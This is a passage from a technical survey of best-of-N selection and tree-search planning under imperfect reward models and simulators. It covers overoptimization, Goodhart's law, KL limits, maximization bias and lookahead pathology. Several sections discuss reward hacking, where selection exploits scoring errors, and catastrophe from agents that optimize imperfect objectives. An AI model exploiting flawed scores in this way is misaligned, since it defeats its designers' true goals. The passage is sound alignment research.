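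The result also depends on what counts as success. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by how often the selected answer beats an ordinary one, and the reward model's error by how often it gets such comparisons wrong. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method can be, up to a logarithmic factor. Their bound still contains an error term that grows with N, so too many candidates can do harm. Their result differs from the earlier one because the hard cases in the earlier proof involve rare answers with very high rewards, and their measure ignores the size of a win. The size of a loss usually matters for a robot, but setting the cup down slightly off target and smashing it could both count as one lost comparison.

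### How much selection the training data supports

Huang and colleagues take the reward model's error as given, although in practice it depends on how much data the model has learned from. Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for that dependence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that selection may use, the best achievable gain in true reward grows as

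√(min(log M, K))

The derivation uses a simple model in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given question. Each comparison involves two answers, so M comparisons carry information about at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. By the same square-root formula that approximates m_N, the best of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above average. A selection that uses K nats can also gain at most σ√(2K). The smaller of the two limits applies, and for suitably chosen comparisons, a selector can achieve a fixed fraction of it even when the labels are noisy.

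In this model, K should grow in step with log(pM). For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1, so N should grow roughly in proportion to pM. If p were 0.001, 30,000 comparisons would support an N of about 80, and 300,000 would support about 800. Increasing N further brings no gain. It does no harm either, because the proofs assume that the selector uses the posterior mean, the same corrected score that Smith and Winkler recommend. A real reward model isn't guaranteed to provide that score, and the authors warn that too large a K risks overoptimization.

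Aouad and colleagues followed the experimental design of Gao and colleagues with newer models. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new questions with 8,192 answers per question. For every M they recorded the highest gold score at any N, then fitted curves with two free parameters to the scores at ten values of M. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve explains, for the smallest proxy and best-of-N.

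| Curve | Noise-free labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

With noisy labels, about a third of the comparisons had the opposite result. The larger proxies gave similar results, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99 for √(log M).

The data clearly rule out gains proportional to M or √M. They barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, which have almost the same shape over this range, and log M fits slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The practical difference could be large at larger M, since √(log M) grows by 40% from 600 comparisons to 300,000, while log M grows by 97%. The fit also doesn't confirm the model's assumptions, because the gold scores weren't normally distributed on the four questions examined.

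### From answers to plans

In a planner, a candidate plan replaces the answer, the policy that proposes plans replaces the language model, and e(a), the total error on a simulated plan, replaces the reward model's error on an answer. A planner that draws N proposals from a fixed policy, as in *Cosmos Policy*, can meet the assumptions of Huang and colleagues. Their ε is then the root-mean-square of e(a) over the policy's proposals. Coverage depends on how often the policy proposes good plans. If one proposal in ten is a grasp by the rim, C is 10 relative to a policy that always grasps by the rim but otherwise moves in the same way.

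The proof requires the plans to be drawn independently, but the simulator's errors on them need not be independent. For example, the simulator may overrate every handle grasp by the same amount, because the bound treats its error as a fixed property of each plan. The bound therefore applies more widely than the normal model, but it gives a more pessimistic result.

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed both effects of N in a planner. A fixed policy proposed up to 75 short action sequences for a simulated robot arm, and a physics simulator scored each for safety and progress. The researchers distorted only the copy of the simulator that did the scoring, either by adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm to the predicted object positions or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They then rescored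 the chosen actions without the distortion, which separates simulator error from scoring error.

When the task was to place a frying pan, increasing N from 5 to 75 raised the chosen actions' predicted score from 0.119 to 0.196, while their undistorted score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed this task, though its completion rate reached 100% with an undistorted simulator. When the task was to hand over a can of soda, safe completions fell from five in ten episodes to one in ten.

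Khattar and colleagues picked these tasks because the effect was strong in them. Across all 60 test cases, more candidates still helped on average.

| | Safe completion | Episodes with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| N = 75, distorted simulators | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| N = 75, undistorted simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Simulator error thus removed about half of the possible improvement in safe completion and four-fifths of the possible reduction in violations. Khattar and colleagues also replayed saved decisions with noisy predicted positions and a rule that accepted only actions predicted to be safe. The rule chose an unsafe action 95 times when it had 5 candidates and 161 times when it had 75. A larger set contained more unsafe actions that were predicted to be safe and scored well.

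The two opposing effects of N therefore carry over to planners, but the α and β of Gao and colleagues describe particular reward models and can't be used to find the best N for a robot. The law for M doesn't transfer directly either, because a simulator is trained on recordings of what happened after an action, not on comparisons between two answers.

How fast the harm grows also depends on the assumptions about the errors. Jia and colleagues assume that the errors average zero, are unrelated to how good the plans really are, and are no more prone to extreme values than normal errors with standard deviation σ. Under these assumptions, they prove that a planner's regret relative to the best candidate in the set is at most 2σ√(2 log N). With σ = 0.01 and N = 10,000, this bound is less than 0.09, whereas the error term of Huang and colleagues is 1.00 for the same typical error. The gap arises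 because Huang and colleagues allow rare, very large errors, which the assumptions of Jia and colleagues rule out.

Planning also involves many selections in a row, whereas a chatbot selects one answer to a question. Khattar and colleagues' robot chose a new action sequence after every five movements, up to 40 times in an episode. One bad choice can ruin the episode or put the robot in a situation that its simulator was not trained on. Bounds for a single selection don't cover these risks.

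CEM departs furthest from the assumptions because it changes the source as it searches. One-shot best-of-N with 9,000 candidates can make a plan at most 9,000 times as likely as it is under the source, and its KL divergence is at most 8.1 nats. If CEM keeps 10 of 300 plans per round and each new distribution matches the plans it kept, a plan can become 30 times as likely per round, or 27,000 times as likely after three rounds and 900 candidates. KL divergence also doesn't provide a common scale for the two methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which also changes its source step by step, needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same proxy score. They advise against using KL divergence to compare methods.

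## How the chance of choosing a simulator error grows with the number of candidates

In best-of-N selection, adding candidates does harm when a few bad candidates score higher than nearly all the good ones. A model with only two probabilities shows how quickly this can happen.

### A model with two probabilities

Suppose a planner draws N independent candidates from a fixed source. Each candidate is good with probability g. With probability q, it is bad, but the simulator overrates it so much that it outscores every accurately scored candidate. The rest are mediocre and score below the good ones. This model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

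A single overrated candidate is enough to win. All N candidates are free of such errors with probability (1 − q)^N, so

P(an error wins) = 1 − (1 − q)^N

A good candidate wins if the set contains no such error and at least one good candidate. The sets without errors include those in which every candidate is mediocre, which have probability (1 − g − q)^N. Subtracting them gives

P(a good candidate wins) = (1 − q)^N − (1 − g − q)^N

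The table uses g = 0.1.

| N | Error wins, q = 0.001 | Good wins, q = 0.001 | Error wins, q = 0.0001 | Good wins, q = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 65% | 0.1% | 65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90% | 1.0% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% | 9.5% | 90% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 63% | 37% |

The chance of a good choice peaks at about 95% near N = 44 when q = 0.001, and at about 99% near N = 66 when q = 0.0001. Making errors ten times rarer raises the best N by only half, but the later fall then takes ten times as many candidates. By the peak, almost every set already contains a good candidate, so adding more mainly increases the chance of an error. The number of candidates needed to reach that point depends mostly on g, while the later fall depends on the product of N and q. With q = 0.001, a planner with more than about 2,300 candidates does worse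 than one that picks at random.

With q = 0.001, going from 10 to 1,000 candidates makes a simulator error 63 times as likely to be chosen, whereas the same increase roughly doubled the disappointment in the normal model of the optimizer's curse. Errors this rare are also easy to miss in testing, since a test on 500 random candidates has a 61% chance of containing none.

The model also comes close to the worst case that Huang and colleagues allow. If each overrating error has size 1 and all other errors are zero, the mean squared error is q over the source's candidates and 1 − (1 − q)^N for the winner. When N · q is small, the winner's mean squared error is almost N · q, which is their upper bound.

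The calculation assumes the same q in every situation. Suppose the simulator makes no such errors in 90% of situations and makes them with probability 0.01 in the other 10%. The average q is still 0.001, but at N = 1,000 the planner chooses an error in only 10% of all decisions instead of 63%. It almost always fails in the difficult situations and almost always succeeds elsewhere. The average result over all situations can therefore keep improving with N while the results in some situations get much worse. This may partly explain why unsafe choices in Khattar and colleagues' replayed decisions rose much more slowly than N.

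### A contest between two highest scores

In practice, few simulator errors produce a score higher than every accurate score. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) does not assume that they do. It studies questions whose answers are either correct or incorrect, and models the outcome of best-of-N by comparing the highest score among the correct answers with the highest score among the incorrect ones. If a share p of all answers is correct, a sample of N contains about pN correct answers and (1 − p)N incorrect ones. In a planner, the two groups would be the plans that succeed and the plans that fail.

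The effect of a second candidate is easy to work out. Selection between two answers matters only if one is correct and the other is not, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Let a be the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. Going from one candidate to two then changes the accuracy by

p(1 − p)(2a − 1)

so the second candidate helps exactly when a is above one half. What happens at very large N depends instead on the upper tails of the two score distributions, that is, on which side produces extremely high scores more often. Combining the two conditions gives four patterns.

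| A correct answer usually outscores an incorrect one | Side with the heavier upper tail | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct | Rises towards 100% |
| No | Correct | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Yes | Incorrect | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| No | Incorrect | Falls towards 0% |

Khalaf and colleagues list these four curves. If the scores of correct answers and the scores of incorrect answers are each normally distributed, no other curve is possible, because the chance that an answer is correct then switches between rising and falling at most once as its score increases.

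For normal scores, Yano and colleagues also estimate where the incorrect side catches up. The highest of N normal draws is roughly the mean plus √(2 log N) standard deviations. Setting the two highest scores equal and solving for N gives

n* = exp((gap in means)² / (2 · (gap in spreads)²))

where the spreads are the two standard deviations. The formula applies when correct answers have the higher mean and incorrect answers the larger spread. With a gap of 1 between the means, a gap of 0.5 between the spreads gives an n* of about 7, and a gap of 0.25 gives about 3,000.

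Yano and colleagues describe n* as a leading-order scale, not the exact best N, although the two agreed well in their simulations. The difference can be large. In the next table, half of all answers are correct. The correct answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the incorrect answers' scores have a mean of 0.

| Standard deviation of incorrect scores | n* | N with the highest accuracy | Highest accuracy | N at which the average top scores are equal |
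|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 7 | 5 | 65% | about 54 |
| 1.25 | about 3,000 | 30 to 40 | 74% | more than 35,000 |

In the second row, a planner that stopped at n* would use about 80 times too many candidates and lose roughly ten percentage points of accuracy, because accuracy starts to fall long before the average top scores of correct and incorrect candidates become equal. That point comes even later than n*, since √(2 log N) overstates the highest of N draws and so makes n* too low an estimate. The formula also leaves out p, but it correctly shows that the useful number of candidates is very sensitive to the difference in spread.

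### Results with real reward models

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 stored answers for each pair. The problems came from mathematics and programming tests. The researchers scored the answers with six reward models and simulated best-of-N by drawing N of the stored answers 1,000 times.

When the score distributions were averaged over the problems for three pairings of a test and a language model, correct answers had the higher mean score with all six reward models, and incorrect answers had the larger spread in 16 of the 18 cases. Counted by individual problem, 71% of cases had both properties, so accuracy in those cases rises and then falls as candidates are added. In 11% of cases, incorrect answers had the higher mean, so selection did harm from the start.

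Even so, accuracy over all problems kept rising. The table gives results for four of the reward models. Its last two columns cover only the problems where overoptimization occurred.

| Reward model | All problems, N = 32 | All problems, N = 8,192 | Affected problems, N = 32 | Affected problems, N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
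| Skywork, 8 billion | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

The 71% is compatible with the rising averages because the fall can begin at an N far larger than any planner would use. With the averaged figures for the table's largest Skywork model, the formula gives an n* of about 125 for school mathematics problems answered by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For harder problems answered by Pythia-12B, the two spreads are almost equal and n* is astronomically large.

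The normal distribution is also only a rough description of these scores. For the reward model RAMO on the Pythia answers, it passed a test of fit for 47% of the correct-answer distributions, while a skewed version passed for 74%. A poor fit matters more here than in most statistics because the choice at large N depends only on the highest scores, where data are scarcest. Yano and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping the search early that uses only the scores.

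Even where adding candidates eventually leads to a correct choice, the failure rate falls slowly. A perfect judge fails only when none of the N answers is correct, and the chance of that falls exponentially with N. Yano and colleagues show that with a real reward model and normally distributed scores, the failure rate falls only about as fast as a power of N.

### Why the tail of the error matters

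In the normal model of the optimizer's curse, where errors are independent of true value, extra candidates never make the choice worse. In the contest above, extra candidates can make it worse, even with normally distributed scores, because incorrect answers have more variable scores than correct ones, so the size of the error depends on how good the answer is.

If errors are independent of true value, adding candidates does harm only when large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses this case. Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Here the measure is the score, and it becomes a target when the planner chooses the candidate with the highest score.

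Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To score 2, a candidate with a true value of 1 needs an error of 1, and a candidate with a true value of 0 needs an error of 2. A score this high is therefore evidence of a high true value only to the extent that errors of 1 are more common than errors of 2. How much more common they are differs greatly among three error distributions with the same standard deviation, 0.1.

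- Under a normal distribution, an error of 1 is e^150 times as likely as an error of 2. The advantage of good candidates grows further as the score rises.
- Under an exponential distribution, an error of 1 is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely. This ratio is the same at every score above 1.
- Under a power law, in which the probability density of an error x is proportional to x^(−3.5), an error of 1 is only 11 times as likely. At a score of 5, where the candidates need errors of 4 and 5, the ratio is down to 2.2.

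The table shows the resulting average true value of candidates with a given score.

| Score | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

With power-law errors, the average returns to 0.50 as the score rises, which is what a random pick would give. A large search reaches such high scores because about one in 2,000 candidates scores above 2, and about one in 36,000 above 5. With normal errors, fewer than one in 100 million candidates scores above 1.5.

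El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it weak Goodhart when further selection is useless, as with exponential errors, and strong Goodhart when it is harmful, as with power-law errors. But if true values also follow a power law, an extreme score may come from an extremely good candidate. The score remains an excellent guide if true values have the heavier tail. If errors have a much heavier tail, selection eventually does harm, although in one of their numerical examples the harm began only among the top one in four million candidates.

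### When the worst candidates have the largest errors

The outcome can be far worse when a candidate's error depends on its true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, differing only in that worse candidates have heavier-tailed errors. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected candidates falls without limit. Comparing the mean and spread of errors on good and bad plans would not reveal the problem.

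Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, study two kinds of dependence. In one, true values and errors are jointly normal and may be correlated. If true values vary more than errors, the average true value keeps rising with the score, even though score and true value become almost uncorrelated among the top candidates. They call this outcome benign. The formula behind it is that a candidate with a score of S has an expected true value of

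S · (t² + c)/(t² + s² + 2c)

where c is the covariance between true value and error, t and s are their standard deviations, and both have a mean of zero. With c = 0 this is the shrinkage formula of the normal model. The fraction becomes negative if t² + c is negative, which requires errors that vary more than true values and tend to be highest for bad candidates. Selection then does harm from the second candidate on. Jointly normal values and errors therefore never produce a rise followed by a fall.

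In the other case, true values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the errors have a heavy tail and are typically larger for candidates with low true values. The average true value then falls towards zero, its minimum, as the score rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that it falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. But lighter tails also make any given high score rarer, so they aren't worse for a planner with a given N. In their example, the two effects cancel. Among the top one in a thousand candidates, the average true value is about 0.001 for every tail they consider, so the result depends on which candidates have the large errors.

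### Why a limit on KL divergence may not help

Designers can limit how far the planner's choices may move from those of its source, measured by KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso argued in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this safeguard fails when errors have heavy tails. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi's summary, there is then always a policy with an arbitrarily high score, a low penalty for moving from the source, and a low true reward.

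Under the power law above, an error at least 10,000 times the smallest possible error has a probability of 10^(−10). Consider a policy that picks a candidate with such an error 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the source. Its average score rises by about 167 times the smallest error, while its true value hardly changes. Its KL divergence from the source is 0.01 · log(0.01/10^(−10)), less a small correction, or about 0.17 nats. Choosing the best of two candidates gives a slightly larger divergence, 0.19 nats. This policy doesn't work with exponential errors, because the probability of an error falls so fast with its size that any given rise in the average score requires a minimum KL divergence.

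Best-of-N cannot behave like this policy because it makes each candidate at most N times as likely as before. The result applies to planners that can choose any distribution over actions within a KL limit.

Many planners also use scores with a fixed range, such as WebDreamer's ratings from 0 to 1. Errors then cannot exceed 1, so they cannot follow a power law. The danger remains, because the model with g and q requires only that a few bad candidates score close to the maximum.

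### When every error is small

The outlook is much better if no candidate has a large error. Let E be the largest size of any candidate's error, in either direction. Let m be the candidate with the highest true value and k the one the planner chooses. Then

V(k) + E ≥ S(k) ≥ S(m) ≥ V(m) − E

so regret, V(m) − V(k), is at most 2E. N does not appear in this bound. If every predicted success rate is within 0.05 of the truth, the planner loses at most 0.10 compared with the best candidate, whether it considers ten candidates or a million.

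In *World Action Planner*, Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) prove a version of this result for a robot. Their planner simulates a proposed movement, corrects it, then simulates several nearby alternatives, and a vision-language model ranks the predicted outcomes. Regret within this set is at most twice the simulator error, E, plus a term for ranking mistakes. They also show that this bound cannot be lower in general, because the simulator can underrate the best candidate by E and overrate another by E.

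The bound is useful only if E is small for all the candidates that the planner considers. Zhang and colleagues define the simulator's error as the largest error in a single planning step, so E can be larger when there are more candidates. In the model with g and q, the chance of at least one overrating error is 1% with ten candidates and 63% with 1,000. If errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the largest overrating and underrating errors among N candidates each average at most σ√(2 log N), so their sum averages at most 2σ√(2 log N), which is the bound of Jia and colleagues. N therefore matters when the limit on errors holds only for the candidates examined so far, rather than for every possible candidate.

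Zhang and colleagues are cautious about their assumption because a video model can be accurate almost everywhere and still generate a single false contact between the gripper and an object, which is enough to reverse a comparison. In the cup example, the error of 0.50 on the handle grasp raises the bound to 1.00, which is uninformative because success rates already lie between 0 and 1.

A tighter bound on regret is the difference between the largest and smallest errors, because an error that all candidates share cancels out. If the simulator overrates every plan by between 0.30 and 0.34, this bound is 0.04, while 2E is 0.68.

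More candidates still help when errors are limited. For a dense grid of N candidates, Zhang and colleagues bound the loss from not trying the exact best action by a term that shrinks as N^(−1/d_a), where d_a is the number of quantities the planner varies. Halving this term takes four times as many candidates for a position on a table, which is described by two numbers, but about a billion times as many for a movement described by 30. Their planner therefore searches over a few target coordinates instead of raw motor commands. Once the other errors dominate, a larger N no longer improves the bound, though Zhang and colleagues stress that the robot's performance may still improve.

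### Very large sets of outcomes

An accurate simulator does not remove errors in the objective, and the more outcomes a planner can bring about, the more of these errors it can find. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that knows its environment perfectly but maximizes an imperfect objective. This agent is equivalent to a planner that has no simulator error and searches every available policy, so all of its error is scoring error.

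They call a result catastrophic if its average true value is below a threshold. The threshold lies between what an agent achieves by optimizing an unrelated objective and what it achieves by acting without any knowledge of the world. They argue that acting without knowledge is usually better. An untrained robot falls over and does little damage, whereas a highly capable robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to suit that goal.

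Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about people's true preferences that the objective must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information in bits ≥ D/p_att

Here p_att is an upper limit on how attainable any one outcome is. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. D measures how far the threshold lies above the value of optimizing an unrelated objective. It is the KL divergence between the flips of two coins, one whose chance of heads is the threshold and one whose chance of heads is slightly above the value of optimizing the unrelated objective.

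A simplified case explains the division by p_att. Suppose each outcome randomly receives one of a million labels, and only outcomes with one particular label turn out to be attainable. The designer must choose the objective without knowing which label that will be. The objective must therefore rank a safe outcome highest within most of the million groups of outcomes that share a label, and each group requires separate information.

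The theorem rests on three conditions.

- The true values of different outcomes are independent and come from the same distribution, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about another.
- Which outcomes are attainable is unrelated to how good they are.
- The objective is fixed before the agent learns about its environment.

The size of the bound depends heavily on the assumed values. With a threshold of 0.5 and a value of 0.01 for the second coin, D is 2.3 bits. If each outcome is attainable with a probability of one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is less than a third of a megabyte. A set of 300,000 comparisons between two answers would supply too little information, since each comparison provides at most one bit. Marklund and colleagues reach far larger numbers for a coding agent by supposing that describing a single outcome takes terabytes and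 that the designer would have to specify millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem supports requirements of that size only if safe outcomes are so rare that identifying even one takes a comparable amount of information.

The least realistic condition is that the outcomes' values are independent, and Marklund and colleagues relax it in a second theorem. They sort outcomes into groups whose members all have the same true value, and assume independence only between groups. The theorem then uses the attainability of a whole group instead of that of a single outcome. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

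Grouping scenes can help a great deal when the task is narrow. Every scene in which the cup stands safely on the shelf could belong to one group, and a capable robot arm can nearly always reach some scene in that group. With p_att = 0.9 and the same D, the bound is only 2.6 bits. The argument therefore applies much more to an agent with open-ended influence over its surroundings than to a robot that puts away cups.

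Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization can be useful. For any limit on the information an objective may contain, however small, some objective within that limit does better than acting without knowledge, provided that the agent stays close enough to its uninformed behaviour. The proof requires that some of the best uninformed policies really are better than others. It shows that a suitable degree of optimization exists, but a designer would still have to find it. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective as the agent acts, which would remove the condition that it is fixed in advance.

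## What deeper search adds

A planner that simulates only the grasp cannot compare plans by whether the cup reaches the shelf. Simulating more steps allows that comparison but exposes the planner to more simulator errors. Each plan has more steps at which the simulator can err, and a planner that searches a full tree also compares far more plans, because every extra level multiplies their number by the number of available actions.

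### Counting simulated steps

Suppose the arm has three possible actions at every step and the planner simulates every sequence of them. Sequences that begin in the same way share their first steps, and the planner simulates each shared step only once. A tree of depth d therefore has

3 + 9 + … + 3^d = (3^(d+1) − 3)/2

distinct steps. Suppose also that the simulator makes an overrating error at each step with probability 0.001, independently of the other steps, and that one such error is enough to make a bad plan win. The table gives the chance of at least one error. Its last column is for a planner that instead samples 100 plans with continuous actions, so that no two plans share a step.

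| Depth | Plans in the tree | Distinct steps | Tree, error rate 0.001 | Tree, error rate 0.0001 | 100 sampled plans, error rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 39 | 4% | 0.4% | 26% |
| 5 | 243 | 363 | 30% | 4% | 39% |
| 7 | 2,187 | 3,279 | 96% | 28% | 50% |
| 9 | 19,683 | 29,523 | over 99.9% | 95% | 59% |

Deeper search encounters more simulator errors mainly because it considers more plans. Between depths 3 and 7, the chance that a given plan contains an error rises only from 0.3% to 0.7%, while the number of plans grows 81-fold. Making the simulator ten times more accurate lets the planner search about two levels deeper with a similar risk of error, because two more levels multiply the number of simulated steps by about nine.

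A planner that samples N plans simulates N · d steps, so its exposure grows only linearly with depth. But the same number of samples covers a smaller share of the possible plans as depth grows. If the arm had three actions per step, 100 samples would include less than 5% of the possible plans at depth 7. Since N and d both add to the exposure, a test that varies only one of them can miss the problem, and Wang and colleagues recommend varying both.

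The calculation treats every step alike, but steps differ in real simulators. An error that overrates a first step raises the scores of a third of all plans in the tree, while one at the last step raises the score of a single plan. The error rate probably also rises with depth. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a safe horizon, a depth within which a planner can avoid a relaxed form of exploitation.

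### Many small errors

The normal model gives a similar result for small errors. Suppose all plans are equally good and each simulated step adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Variances add, so the total error of a plan has standard deviation s√d. With b actions per step there are b^d plans, and the highest of that many standard normal draws is roughly √(2 log b^d), or √(2d log b). The average disappointment is therefore about

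s√d · √(2d log b) = s · d · √(2 log b)

When a planner searches a tree, the expected overestimate of the chosen plan's value grows in proportion to depth, by about 1.48s per level when b = 3. If the planner instead samples a fixed number of plans, the overestimate is s√d · m_N, which grows only as the square root of depth.

The formula treats the plans' errors as independent, although plans that share steps also share errors. Mathematicians study this structure as a branching random walk, in which every particle splits into several at each step and each new particle then moves by its own random amount. A particle's path corresponds to a plan, and its position to the plan's accumulated error. For two branches per step, Fang and Zeitouni (2011), in *Branching Random Walks in Time Inhomogeneous Environments*, give the highest position after d steps as

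s · d · √(2 log 2) − (3/2) · s · log d/√(2 log 2)

plus a random amount that stays bounded as d grows. For 2^d independent walks the leading term is the same, and the factor 3/2 becomes 1/2. Shared steps thus reduce the optimism only by an amount that grows with log d. *Extrema of log-correlated random variables* (2016) shows where the reduction comes from. At every level, the path that ends highest must stay below a barrier set by the few particles that exist there, and a random walk does so with a probability of only about 1/d.

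These corrections still matter at the depths that planners use. The next table gives the average disappointment for b = 3, in units of s.

| Depth | Formula | Independent plans | Tree with shared steps | 100 sampled plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 7 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 6.6 |

Sharing protects the planner even less if errors grow with depth. Fang and Zeitouni examine walks whose steps have standard deviation s₁ in the first half and s₂ in the second. If s₂ is larger, the maximum differs from that of independent walks by only a bounded amount, and its leading term is d · √((s₁² + s₂²) log 2). With s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 3, that is 2.63 per step. With the two values swapped, it is only 2.35, although each plan's total error has the same variance. The order matters because a tree has few early steps and very many late ones, so a search has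 many more late errors to select from.

As with N, choices can improve even as disappointment grows. If each step also adds a real difference between plans with standard deviation t, then t²/(t² + s²) of the winner's score is real, and the winner's true value also grows with depth. Deeper search makes the choice worse only if later steps are much less reliable than earlier ones. Suppose s = t in the first half of the steps. Fang and Zeitouni's formulas imply that, in a large tree, simulating the second half too improves the choice unless its errors are more than about 3.6 times as large as those in the first half. Beyond that point, noise from the late steps outweighs the more reliable information about the early ones. A planner could avoid this by shrinking the scores of the late steps.

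### Taking a maximum at every node

Many tree searches work backwards from the last level, setting each state's value to the highest value among its actions and using that number one level up. Each maximum is subject to the optimizer's curse, so the next level takes a maximum over numbers that are already too high. With three equally good actions per state and an error of standard deviation s at every step, the value is too high on average by 0.85s after one level, 1.9s after two and 3.1s after three.

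The bias can change which action the planner chooses because it differs between branches. Suppose one first action leaves nine possible continuations, another leaves one, and all ten are equally good. If each continuation's score has an independent error with standard deviation s, the action with nine continuations scores 1.49s higher on average because it has more chances to be overrated. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) gives a general upper limit on the bias, which for M options with equally variable errors is s√(M − 1), or 2.83s for nine.

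The same bias affects Q-learning, in which an agent learns the value of each action partly from the highest estimated value in the next state. In 2010, Hado van Hasselt proposed a remedy called the double estimator, which uses one set of estimates to pick the best action and an independent set to estimate that action's value. A second estimate can correct a planner's forecast in the same way.

*Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) explains that the double estimator's result is too low instead of too high because the first set sometimes picks an inferior action. Suppose two actions have true values of 0 and 1, and their estimates have standard normal errors. The true maximum is 1, but the ordinary maximum averages 1.20 and the double estimator averages 0.76.

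In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) added a tree search to Atari agents that had already learned to estimate the value of each action. The search used the game emulator as its simulator, so every predicted state and reward was exact, and only the estimated value at the end of each branch could be wrong. The search still lowered the score in many games, sometimes to the level of random play, with the worst losses at depth one.

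In one frame of Breakout, where a paddle has to hit a falling ball, the agent without search correctly moved left. With a one-step search, it moved right. It had often visited the states that follow from moving left, and it correctly gave the next one a low value because it was about to lose the ball. It had rarely visited the states that follow from the other moves, and it overrated them. In the game Frostbite, the agent chose the same action with and without one-step search in only 2% of states.

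Hallak and colleagues explain this with a model in which value estimates have larger errors after actions that the agent rarely takes, so the maximum over those branches has a larger upward bias. With search depth d and A actions, the bias grows as √(d log A) rather than in proportion to d, because each plan contains one error at its end instead of one per step. Discounting multiplies values d steps ahead by γ^d, where γ is below 1. This eventually shrinks the bias, but with γ = 0.99 the discounted bias keeps growing until about depth 50. When Hallak and colleagues subtracted the estimated difference in bias from the rarely taken branches, scores rose steadily with depth and more than doubled in several games. This supports their explanation, since the correction left the agents' value estimates unchanged.

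### Lookahead pathology

Researchers on game-playing programs found a similar effect decades earlier. Until about 1980, they almost universally believed that deeper search leads to better moves. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, described an infinite class of games in which deeper search makes decisions more and more random. This effect is called lookahead pathology. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) credits Nau and Beal with discovering its cause, which is that minimax can amplify errors in the evaluation of positions. Minimax, the standard search rule for two-player games, takes the highest value where the program moves and the lowest where its opponent moves.

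Search can make an evaluator's errors more frequent. Suppose each position has two possible moves and the evaluator independently misjudges 10% of the positions at the end of the search. If the program is to move in a lost position, both moves lead to lost positions, and the search misjudges the original position if the evaluator overrates either one. This happens 19% of the time and is a form of the optimizer's curse in a game where every position is either won or lost.

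The error rate after two levels depends on how similar neighbouring positions are. If both moves always lead to the same result, it falls from 10% to between 2% and 4%. If a player who can win always has one winning and one losing move, it rises to 17%.

*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) showed that searching deeper can lead to worse moves, using a game devised by Judea Pearl. The board is a grid of random ones and zeros. The players take turns cutting it in half and discarding one half, and the last square decides who wins. The program evaluates a position by counting its ones. Nau calculated how often minimax picks the winning move when one move wins and the other loses, so that guessing is right half the time. In positions ten moves from the end, minimax was right 67% of the time at depth 1, 65% to 66% at depths 4 to 7, and 58% at depth 8. At depth 9 it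 was always right, because the count is exact so close to the end.

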